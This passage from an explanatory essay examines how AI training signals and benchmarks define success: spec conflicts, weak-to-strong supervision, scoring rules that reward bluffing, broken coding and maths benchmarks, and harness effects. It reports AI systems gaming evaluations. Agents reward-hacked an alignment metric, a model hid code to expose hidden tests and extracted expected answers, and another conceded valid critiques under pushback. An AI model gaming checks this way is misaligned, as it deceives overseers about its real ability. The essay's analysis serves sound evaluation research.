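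Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each response on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. If half the models scored 6 on a value and half scored 3, the standard deviation would be 1.5, the threshold the researchers used. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

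Models from different companies may respond differently because the companies want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at five OpenAI models, which all had the same Model Spec. Three models from different companies graded each response against the spec, and the majority decided whether it passed. All five responses failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of those where the five models disagreed strongly. If five very different responses all break the spec, there may be no response that satisfies it.

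They found outright conflicts of this sort. Under the Spec, models had to assume that users have good intentions, but also avoid giving out dangerous information. When a request could have come from either a genuine researcher or somebody planning harm, a model would break one of these principles whether it answered or refused.

Elsewhere the Spec gave too little guidance. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others just refused. All the responses complied with the Spec, so a developer who trained on compliance alone would have no reason to prefer the helpful ones.

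The graders also disagreed about what the Spec required. One flagged 48% of 5,000 responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, and the other two flagged about 36% each. Any two graders agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses. If each had flagged 40% at random, they would have agreed 52% of the time. The reported Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 means that their average agreement of 72% was about 42% of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement.

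One dispute concerned a parent who wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. The model wrote one that contained no false statements, so one grader passed it. Another failed it because leaving out two well-established theories makes a science course inaccurate. The Spec required accuracy but didn't specify whether an omission could make a course inaccurate. If developers used these graders to produce rewards, the reward for the same response would depend on which grader marked it.

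The scenarios were designed to be difficult, so these percentages don't describe ordinary conversations. They also come from the 2025 versions of the models and the Spec, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the conflicts since. The researchers didn't check responses against Anthropic's constitution, because OpenAI's Spec was then the only detailed specification available to the public. A document that gives reasons might work better for the home-school request, since a grader could consider the purpose of the accuracy rule. It might also leave graders more room to disagree.

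### Comparing the methods

| Method | Coverage | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers | Questions with one short answer | Finding or writing an answer key | Rewards a right answer from bad reasoning |
| Unit tests | What code does on chosen inputs | Writing enough tests | Passes code that fails on other inputs |
| Formal proofs | Claims that people can state formally | Translating the claim and checking the translation | Proves something nobody meant |
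| Rubrics | Almost any written answer | Expert time, and a capable judge | Rewards what is on the list and misses the rest |
| Checks with demonstrations | Checkable tasks with good examples | Collecting examples and keeping training stable | Copies faults that the examples share |
| Behaviour specifications | Almost any conversation | Drafting, revising and applying the document | Different graders read it differently |

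A developer can combine several of these. Robinson compares benchmarks for evaluating models to American school exams, many of which combine multiple-choice questions with written answers marked against a rubric. A developer can also use different methods for different parts of the same answer. For instance, a proof checker could confirm a mathematical argument, while a rubric covers whether a student could follow the explanation.

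Combining the results into one score again raises the problem of how to weight them. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) avoid fixing the weights during training by giving a model a separate output layer for each objective, such as accuracy or engagement. A tutor could then ask for more engaging explanations in one lesson and more rigorous ones in the next without retraining the model. Someone still has to write down what "engaging" means or supply examples of it.

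## Whether a system can learn a target nobody has written down

Developers can sometimes do without a written standard. The legal experts described above could recognise good work when they compared pieces two at a time, even though their rubrics failed to capture it. If recognition is enough to train on, the training signal can track a target that nobody has defined, and the fourth premise of the argument is much weaker.

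### A backflip learned from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. One example was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons, as in the first section, and kept collecting comparisons and updating the model while the robot practised. For each pair of video clips, each one or two seconds long, a person picked the better clip, called them equal, or said that they couldn't be compared. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards the model predicted at each moment.

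The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Each comparison had four possible responses, so the 900 answers contain at most 225 bytes of information, about as much as two sentences of text. The robot learned the rest by trial and error in the simulator. The raters were the researchers themselves, who knew the method well.

Christiano and colleagues tested learning from comparisons on tasks with a known score, so they could measure how much worse it did than training on the score itself. In simulated robotics, 700 comparisons gave nearly the same results. Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. With human feedback, the system never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

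The feedback also had to continue during training, because a policy produces new behaviour as it changes, and nobody has judged that behaviour yet. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start, it captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies.

Later experiments show that success depends on the design of the reward model as well as the amount of feedback. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used 350 comparisons to train the same method to do as many backflips as possible in eight seconds, and it did one. *Preference Transformer* (2023) obtained double backflips from 300 comparisons. Its reward model could take earlier moments into account, while one that scored each moment separately failed. Recognising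 a double backflip requires counting rotations, which can't be done from a single moment.

### Notions a pretrained model may already have

A language model starts with much more than Hopper did. Its training text includes book reviews, edited drafts and arguments about style, so it may already represent something like "good writing", even though nobody defined it. Training would then only have to select that concept from the many the model has.

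Selecting a notion that a model already has takes much less feedback than teaching it a new one. If a model had 1,000 candidate notions and one of them was exactly right, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers could in principle identify it, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A million candidates would take 20 answers.

Some evidence suggests that large models work this way. On many of the seven language tasks tested in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the largest models did about as well with five labelled examples in the prompt as they did after training on a labelled dataset. Five examples can show a model which question to answer, but they are too few to teach it what a sentiment is.

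Selection can also lead to the wrong notion. Suppose raters choose the better of two essays 95% of the time, and in the other 5% choose a worse essay that flatters them. "Writing these raters like" matches all of their answers, while "good writing" matches 95%. After 20 comparisons, there is a 36% chance that no exception has come up, in which case both notions fit perfectly. After 200, that chance is less than 1 in 20,000, so the wrong notion almost certainly fits better. The developer has to hope that "good writing" is much easier for the model to learn, or stop training before the exceptions have had much effect.

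### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor, trained it on correct labels, and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to measure how well it could do, and called that performance the ceiling.

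Their measure, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), is

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and are old now. The results differed a great deal between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of a further method |
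|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size helped, most of all for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Intermediate sizes made no difference |

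The confidence term rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. It improved performance most when the student was far more capable than its supervisor, and slightly reduced it when the two were close in capability.

The third task is the most relevant to undefined targets, because it concerns open-ended answers that people judge by preference, and it had the worst results. Selecting an existing notion seems to have worked much better for judging whether a review is positive than for judging which answer people would prefer.

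The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer than smaller ones did. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the labels once, much as in the essay example. Stopping training at the peak raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

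Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising superhuman models may be harder than their experiments suggest. First, the students' pretraining text already contained examples of people doing the tested tasks well, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work. Second, pretraining text contains many human mistakes but may contain few like a small model's, so a model may copy a human supervisor's errors more easily.

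### What later studies of weak supervision found

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the experiment in 2024 with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. Students consistently beat their supervisors across 21 language datasets. Most modifications the group tried didn't help, though a version of the confidence term may have.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extended the method to tasks where a model takes a series of actions. The student models learned from a weaker model's attempts, including failed ones, and consistently beat that model. The paper reports that they recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance.

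Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a much larger figure. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on the problem, using a chat dataset and small Qwen models, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

That result is weaker evidence about undefined targets than it seems. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine instances of Claude had access to an evaluation server. Calculating a PGR requires the correct answers, so the agents had a precise score to guide their search for a training method. According to The Decoder's headline, the results also vanished in production. Anthropic says in its technical account that the agents hacked the reward in ways it hadn't anticipated, and it now considers designing good evaluations the main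 bottleneck for such work.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Part of the explanation is that the student averages out its teacher's random errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether differences in what the two models know also contribute. A student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75% if the two start out right about different things and the student keeps some of what it already knew. In Moniri and Hassani's theoretical model, described in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and gets the hard ones from its own pretraining.

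*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. The reasoning is simplest for squared error. Let S be the set of rules that the student can learn, and assume that mixing two rules in S always gives another rule in S. Training finds the rule s in S that is closest to the teacher's rule t. If the target g is also in S, then

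E[(t − g)²] ≥ E[(t − s)²] + E[(s − g)²]

The left side is the teacher's error, and the last term is the student's. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the disagreement between them is 0.16, the student's error is at most 0.09.

The student improves on the teacher here because it can't reproduce all of the teacher's errors. If S contains the teacher's rule, that rule is the closest one, so the student copies it exactly and doesn't improve. The guarantee therefore depends on the student being able to represent the target but not the teacher's errors. A model pretrained on human text may well be able to represent both.

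### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

Developers could avoid the problem if training on mathematics and code also improved models at tasks whose answers nobody can check. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested over 20 models that did well in mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains did not carry over to other areas.

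They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems, using two methods. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers raised its average score on four non-reasoning tests from 45.7% to 53.2%. Training it to imitate a larger model's correct solutions lowered that average to 29.0% or 21.1%, depending on the kind of solution. So the effect of mathematics training on other tasks can depend on the training method. But these tests all have correct answers, such as whether a response followed an instruction, so they don't show what happens on tasks that have none.

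Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying the subject of the prompts and the source of the reward separately. In some runs, an automatic checker compared the final answer with the correct one. In others, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer. The last column below gives the model's length-adjusted win rate in open-ended comparisons judged by another language model.

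| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | Open-ended wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects | Checker | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Some skill did carry over, since training on checked mathematics produced 45% of the open-ended gain that chat training produced. Part of that gain may have come from simply learning to respond to requests. The untrained model had never learned to hold a conversation, so any practice at answering would probably help. Training on 46 times as many checkable prompts didn't close the gap, and the resulting model had a win rate of only 30.3%.

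In the other direction, chat training improved mathematics nearly as much as checking answers did, except on the hardest competition problems, even though it never used a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may encode something about correctness. The result supports the case for learning from recognition, but only tentatively, because an older Qwen model also improved at mathematics with random rewards.

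The open-ended results depend on a model's judgments. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, chat training won 21.9% and checked mathematics 8.9%. The order was the same as with the other judge, but the scores were far lower. Neither set of scores establishes what human readers would have preferred.

### Tasks that nobody can repeat cheaply

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks even a checkable target may not be enough. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he asks why models had been so slow to learn to use ordinary software, when it is easy to check whether an order went through. He answers that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point.

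A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a program, but they can't all try the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites, though Patel says this takes a lot of labour. They can't copy the conditions for winning an election or building a company, and the result may take years.

Suppose one campaign strategy wins 50% of the time and another wins 55%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference reliably from wins and losses alone would take about 1,600 attempts with each strategy. No politician fights that many elections, so people who learn from a handful must be getting much more out of each one than whether they won. Patel's underlying complaint is that models learn very little from each attempt.

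He grants that other things, such as a shortage of good visual training data, may have slowed progress. He also calls it an open empirical question whether training on enough checkable tasks would produce general skill. His argument concerns a limit other than a missing definition of the correct output, since people agree on who won an election.

### The dispute over taste

In Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues that some abilities can't be trained. He distinguishes objective intelligence, used for problems with verifiable solutions, from subjective intelligence, used for questions like how to live a good life. Writing requires both. He says models have mastered grammar, but their prose doesn't move him, and he has seen no improvement in that since 2022. He finds it hard to say what is missing, and concludes that "you can't minimize what you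 can't measure".

Mastroianni's own account undermines that last step. He notices the problem within a few sentences and reports remarkable agreement about it among people who care about words. The researchers watching Hopper were in roughly the same position. They couldn't easily put their judgements into a formula, so they measured them by asking which clip was better. Mastroianni also argues that a machine can't know what a reader feels, but a reward model doesn't need feelings to predict which of two paragraphs readers will like, just as Hopper's reward model didn't need to experience a flip.

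A better argument for Mastroianni's side is that the target may change. A striking phrase stops being striking once a model has used it in a million answers, so training on comparisons readers made last year may reward phrases they are now tired of. Good judges of prose are also scarce, and ordinary raters may prefer the style he dislikes.

Measured results don't yet settle whether a system can learn a target nobody has written down. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes training one model to compare two pieces of creative writing, then using its comparisons to train a model that writes. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that a learned reward meant to recognise expert writing can no longer separate the human text from the generated text. That could mean that the writing became very good or that the reward couldn't detect the remaining differences, and only readers could determine which.

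Research papers raise a similar problem. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) scored 39 papers written by Anthropic's Claude Code agent and 200 submitted by people to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, between the human papers that the conference rejected (5.34) and those it accepted (5.59). Papers by two other agents averaged 4.93 and 4.24. But the averages for accepted and rejected papers differ by only 0.25 points, while the scores for Claude Code's papers had a standard deviation of 0.70. Because the scores barely distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones, they are weak evidence of whether an agent has good research judgement.

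The Algorithmic Bridge attributes the obstacle to business rather than training. It argues that taste is mostly rejecting things, and that companies want assistants that please everyone. When its author sent the essay to Claude Fable 5.2, the model listed five flaws, then conceded all of them under pushback. The essay opens by claiming that AI will never develop taste, but later says that AI isn't intrinsically incapable of it. If the later claim is right, companies could train for taste but choose not to.

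These disputes mix up three different claims about a target:

- *Nobody can define it.* You can test this by asking experts for a rubric and checking whether it reproduces their own rankings. For the legal work, it didn't.
- *Nobody can recognise it.* Here you would show qualified people the outputs without saying who wrote them, and see whether their verdicts agree with each other and with whatever emerges later.
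- *Nobody has trained for it yet.* To find out, you would collect those verdicts, train on them, and ask a new group of judges whether the outputs had improved.

A target can pass one of these tests and fail another. The rules of chess fully define whether a position is a win with perfect play, but nobody can recognise a win in most positions. No rules fully define good prose, but people can recognise it. Mastroianni's evidence supports the first claim about prose and counts against the second. To establish that taste can't be trained, he would need to show that a serious attempt at the third test, using judges he respects, had failed.

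### Outputs that evaluators cannot judge

A system can learn from people recognising correct outputs only when people can tell which outputs are correct. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether the program does what the user intended or is safe to run.

Suppose that out of every 100 programs a model writes, 30 are correct, 50 have obvious faults and 20 have subtle faults that reviewers miss. Training on the reviewers' verdicts could remove the obvious faults. If the other two kinds stayed in the same ratio, 60 of every 100 programs would then be correct and 40 subtly faulty. The share of correct programs would have doubled, even though the reviewers miss some faults. But they would now approve every program, so their verdicts couldn't improve the model any further.

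Pretraining might still help if the model can distinguish subtly faulty code from correct code. Weak-to-strong training is based on this hope, but the developer would have to trust a distinction that no reviewer can confirm.

### Evaluators who share a bias

Evaluators who could judge each output may still share the same bias. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that fits its supervisor's labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a case where the model's original training data and the weak labels are both biased. In general, no mixture of the two leads to the target, however much data there is. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that most studies assume clean data, while in practice both the teacher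 and the data often have systematic biases.

Evaluators with different backgrounds help if their biases differ, because the developer can then see where they disagree. A language model added as another judge may help less than it seems to, because it learned from much the same human writing. If most people believe a false claim about nutrition, a chatbot that repeats it may score well with the human raters, the reward model trained on their ratings, and the judge model added to check both.

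## How tests and scoring rules define success

Developers test a model to find out whether training worked, so the test needs its own definition of a correct output. Most tests are *benchmarks*, fixed collections of tasks with a fixed scoring method. During development, developers keep the data, designs and training methods that raise the score, so the benchmark works like a slower training signal even if the model never trains on its questions. Afterwards, they cite the score as evidence that the model has improved. If a benchmark counts some kind of bad output as correct, developers will select for that output and then report the result as progress.

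A benchmark can also set the aims of many companies at once. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes developers moving from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks on which models were nearing the top score, to the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The center also began tracking the new set, which it considered a clearer sign of advanced coding ability. OpenAI's audits, described below, found serious faults in both sets.

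### Why right-or-wrong marking favours guessing

Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring rule helps explain why language models still state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. On such a benchmark, a random date would earn 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" would earn nothing.

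If a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions suggested that "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing a falsehood. Four of the ten also used a language model as the grader, which may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

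Models begin to produce false answers when they first learn from text, and scoring explains why the problem persists. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to abstain, but that would lower its score on most benchmarks.

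OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Scoring by accuracy alone ranks o4-mini slightly higher, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

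*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and describes the ideal model as one that doesn't attempt questions when it isn't confident of the answer. But people often quote only the accuracy, so a benchmark can record abstentions without giving developers any reason to want them.

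### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and stating it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence p in its answer can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

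With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% confident should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% confidence it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, the two choices are worth the same. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above about 67%.)

Applying penalties to the SimpleQA answers reverses the order of the two models.

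| Points per 100 questions | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points puts gpt-5-thinking-mini first. But neither model was told about a penalty before answering, so the last two columns don't show how well they would do if they could adjust to one.

Some human exams also deduct points for wrong answers. Several Indian entrance exams do this or have done so in the past, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the rule beforehand, so they can decide when a guess is worthwhile.

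In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating the scoring rule would also change which models look best. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard, in which it answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

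When the questions didn't include the scoring rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions included the rule, every model scored higher with the safeguard at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With no penalty, the model had no reason to abstain, so it chose the better of its two answers. Including the rule also made the accuracy comparison fairer. Once both models were instructed to make their best guess, the mini model that had often abstained became more accurate than o4-mini.

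### Objections to penalising wrong answers

The same experiment shows that stating a penalty isn't enough to stop bad guesses. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, lower than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct. The models had been told the penalty, so they were either overestimating their chances of being right or failing to act on those estimates.

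One problem with the rule is that the program that always abstains ranks first, though it is useless to anyone with a question. How a wrong answer compares with no answer depends on the use, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that no single penalty suits every case. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Their rule also treats a date wrong by a day the same as one wrong by a century, and it has no category for vague but true answers such as "sometime in autumn".

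Grading mistakes also shift the confidence threshold for answering. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, but the grader marks 20% of wrong answers as correct. Answering with confidence p then earns p + (1 − p)(0.2 − 0.8 × 3) points on average, which is positive when p is above about 69%, instead of the 75% required with an accurate grader. Accepting more wrong answers lowers the threshold further and increases the reward for bluffing.

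It is harder to determine how much benchmarks contribute to false answers. Kalai and colleagues show that common scoring rules reward guessing, and developers plausibly respond to those rules. Their experiment shows which technique a developer would prefer under each rule, but not that companies would train their models differently if popular benchmarks changed.

### Benchmarks with faulty answers

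A fair scoring rule still depends on the benchmark recognising correct answers. In 2026, audits of three prominent benchmarks found that it often didn't.

| Benchmark | Tasks checked | Who checked them | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The 138 of 500 that an OpenAI model often failed | At least six software engineers per task, for OpenAI | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 public tasks by an automated filter, then 286 in depth | AI agents with a researcher, and separately five engineers per task, for OpenAI | 27.4% by the first method, 34.1% by the second |
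| FrontierMath | All 350 mathematics problems | Epoch AI, using AI and then human reviewers | 42% |

SWE-bench Verified uses tasks drawn from bug reports and requests on public software projects. To pass a task, a model must change the code so that it passes hidden unit tests. The benchmark came from a 2024 clean-up in which three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to select the 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the findings of a closer review in February.

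In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task, so a program that did the same job under another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests checked for three.

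The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If those were impossible to pass honestly and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model's score at the time was 80.9%, so those tasks could account for most of its shortfall from 100%. A higher score might even be a sign that a model had seen the answers during training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled a parameter from the software's later release notes. Some models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could also reproduce the original human fixes, so they had evidently seen at least some of the answers.

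OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every working task and no broken ones would have scored between 66% and 73%, depending on which of two reviews is right. So at least 8 to 14 percentage points of the top score came from broken tasks.

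Some of those passes may have come from tests that accepted incomplete work. Reviewers identified this as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks using one method and 9.4% using the other, too few to account for all the extra passes. To get the rest, a model would have to guess details that the task left out or already have them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

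OpenAI has a stake in these results because its own models compete on both benchmarks. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports an independent audit of the full set and estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This count is lower than OpenAI's, but it covers only ambiguous tasks and overly strict tests, whereas OpenAI's also includes tests that are too easy to pass.

The two OpenAI audits also differed in which errors they could find. In the first, engineers examined only tasks that a model often failed. An audit like this tends to find tests that reject good work, which make models look worse than they are, but miss tests that accept bad work and make models look better, because models are more likely to pass tasks with such tests.

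Reviewers found errors in FrontierMath, even though its answers should be easier to establish, since expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems and each has a definite answer. In May, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June, after human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

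The hardest level, Tier 4, had 50 problems, of which Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. If the recorded answers to all 19 were wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62% on the old version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. Epoch normally scores models on the 41 problems it keeps private, so 98% would mean solving all but one of them.

A score that high is some evidence that the corrected answers are right, because a model that works out a problem independently is unlikely to arrive at somebody else's mistake. This reasoning fails if the model has seen the answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so outsiders have to trust that the company did not train on that part. With only one problem left unsolved, Tier 4 can also no longer show whether a later model is better.

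OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, with trained reviewers judging each solution as a whole. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, and a reviewer can accept a good solution that the task writer didn't foresee. But this approach costs much more than running tests, and the score depends on the reviewers' judgement.

### When cheating counts as success

Even with correct answers and working tests, someone has to decide which ways of passing are legitimate. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different results.

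| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to score better. One model it tested hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another case extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

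For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the researchers discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it falls below eight hours under the first rule and above it under the other two.

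METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how much honest work the model did. But this may underestimate what the model could do, because a model that finds a shortcut might have solved the task properly without one. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets past the tests, which matters to a security team but isn't the programming skill that METR set out to measure. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating requires assuming that the tasks a model cheats on are otherwise like the rest. Here, it also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate most depended on.

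Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest of the three figures would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

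METR adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, as in Hoang's chess experiment. So the measured horizon may also depend on how clearly the instructions state what isn't allowed.

### Two scores for one model

In September, GPT-6 Astra received two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the tests used different *harnesses*, the software that presents each game to the model and carries out its moves.

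The Standard harness from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so it can build on earlier work.

The choice of harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at the highest reasoning setting, but 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none". On games it solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used about half as many tokens.

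OpenAI had been arguing for such features since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. When Astra came out, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, an eightfold improvement that still left more than a third of the possible score unearned.

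ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which it treats as measuring different things. The Standard harness tests models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests each model with its maker's tools, which is closer to what a customer would get. There is a reasonable case for each. A person playing these games remembers their earlier reasoning, so removing a model's earlier reasoning may handicap the model. On the other hand, ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and believes such a system should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

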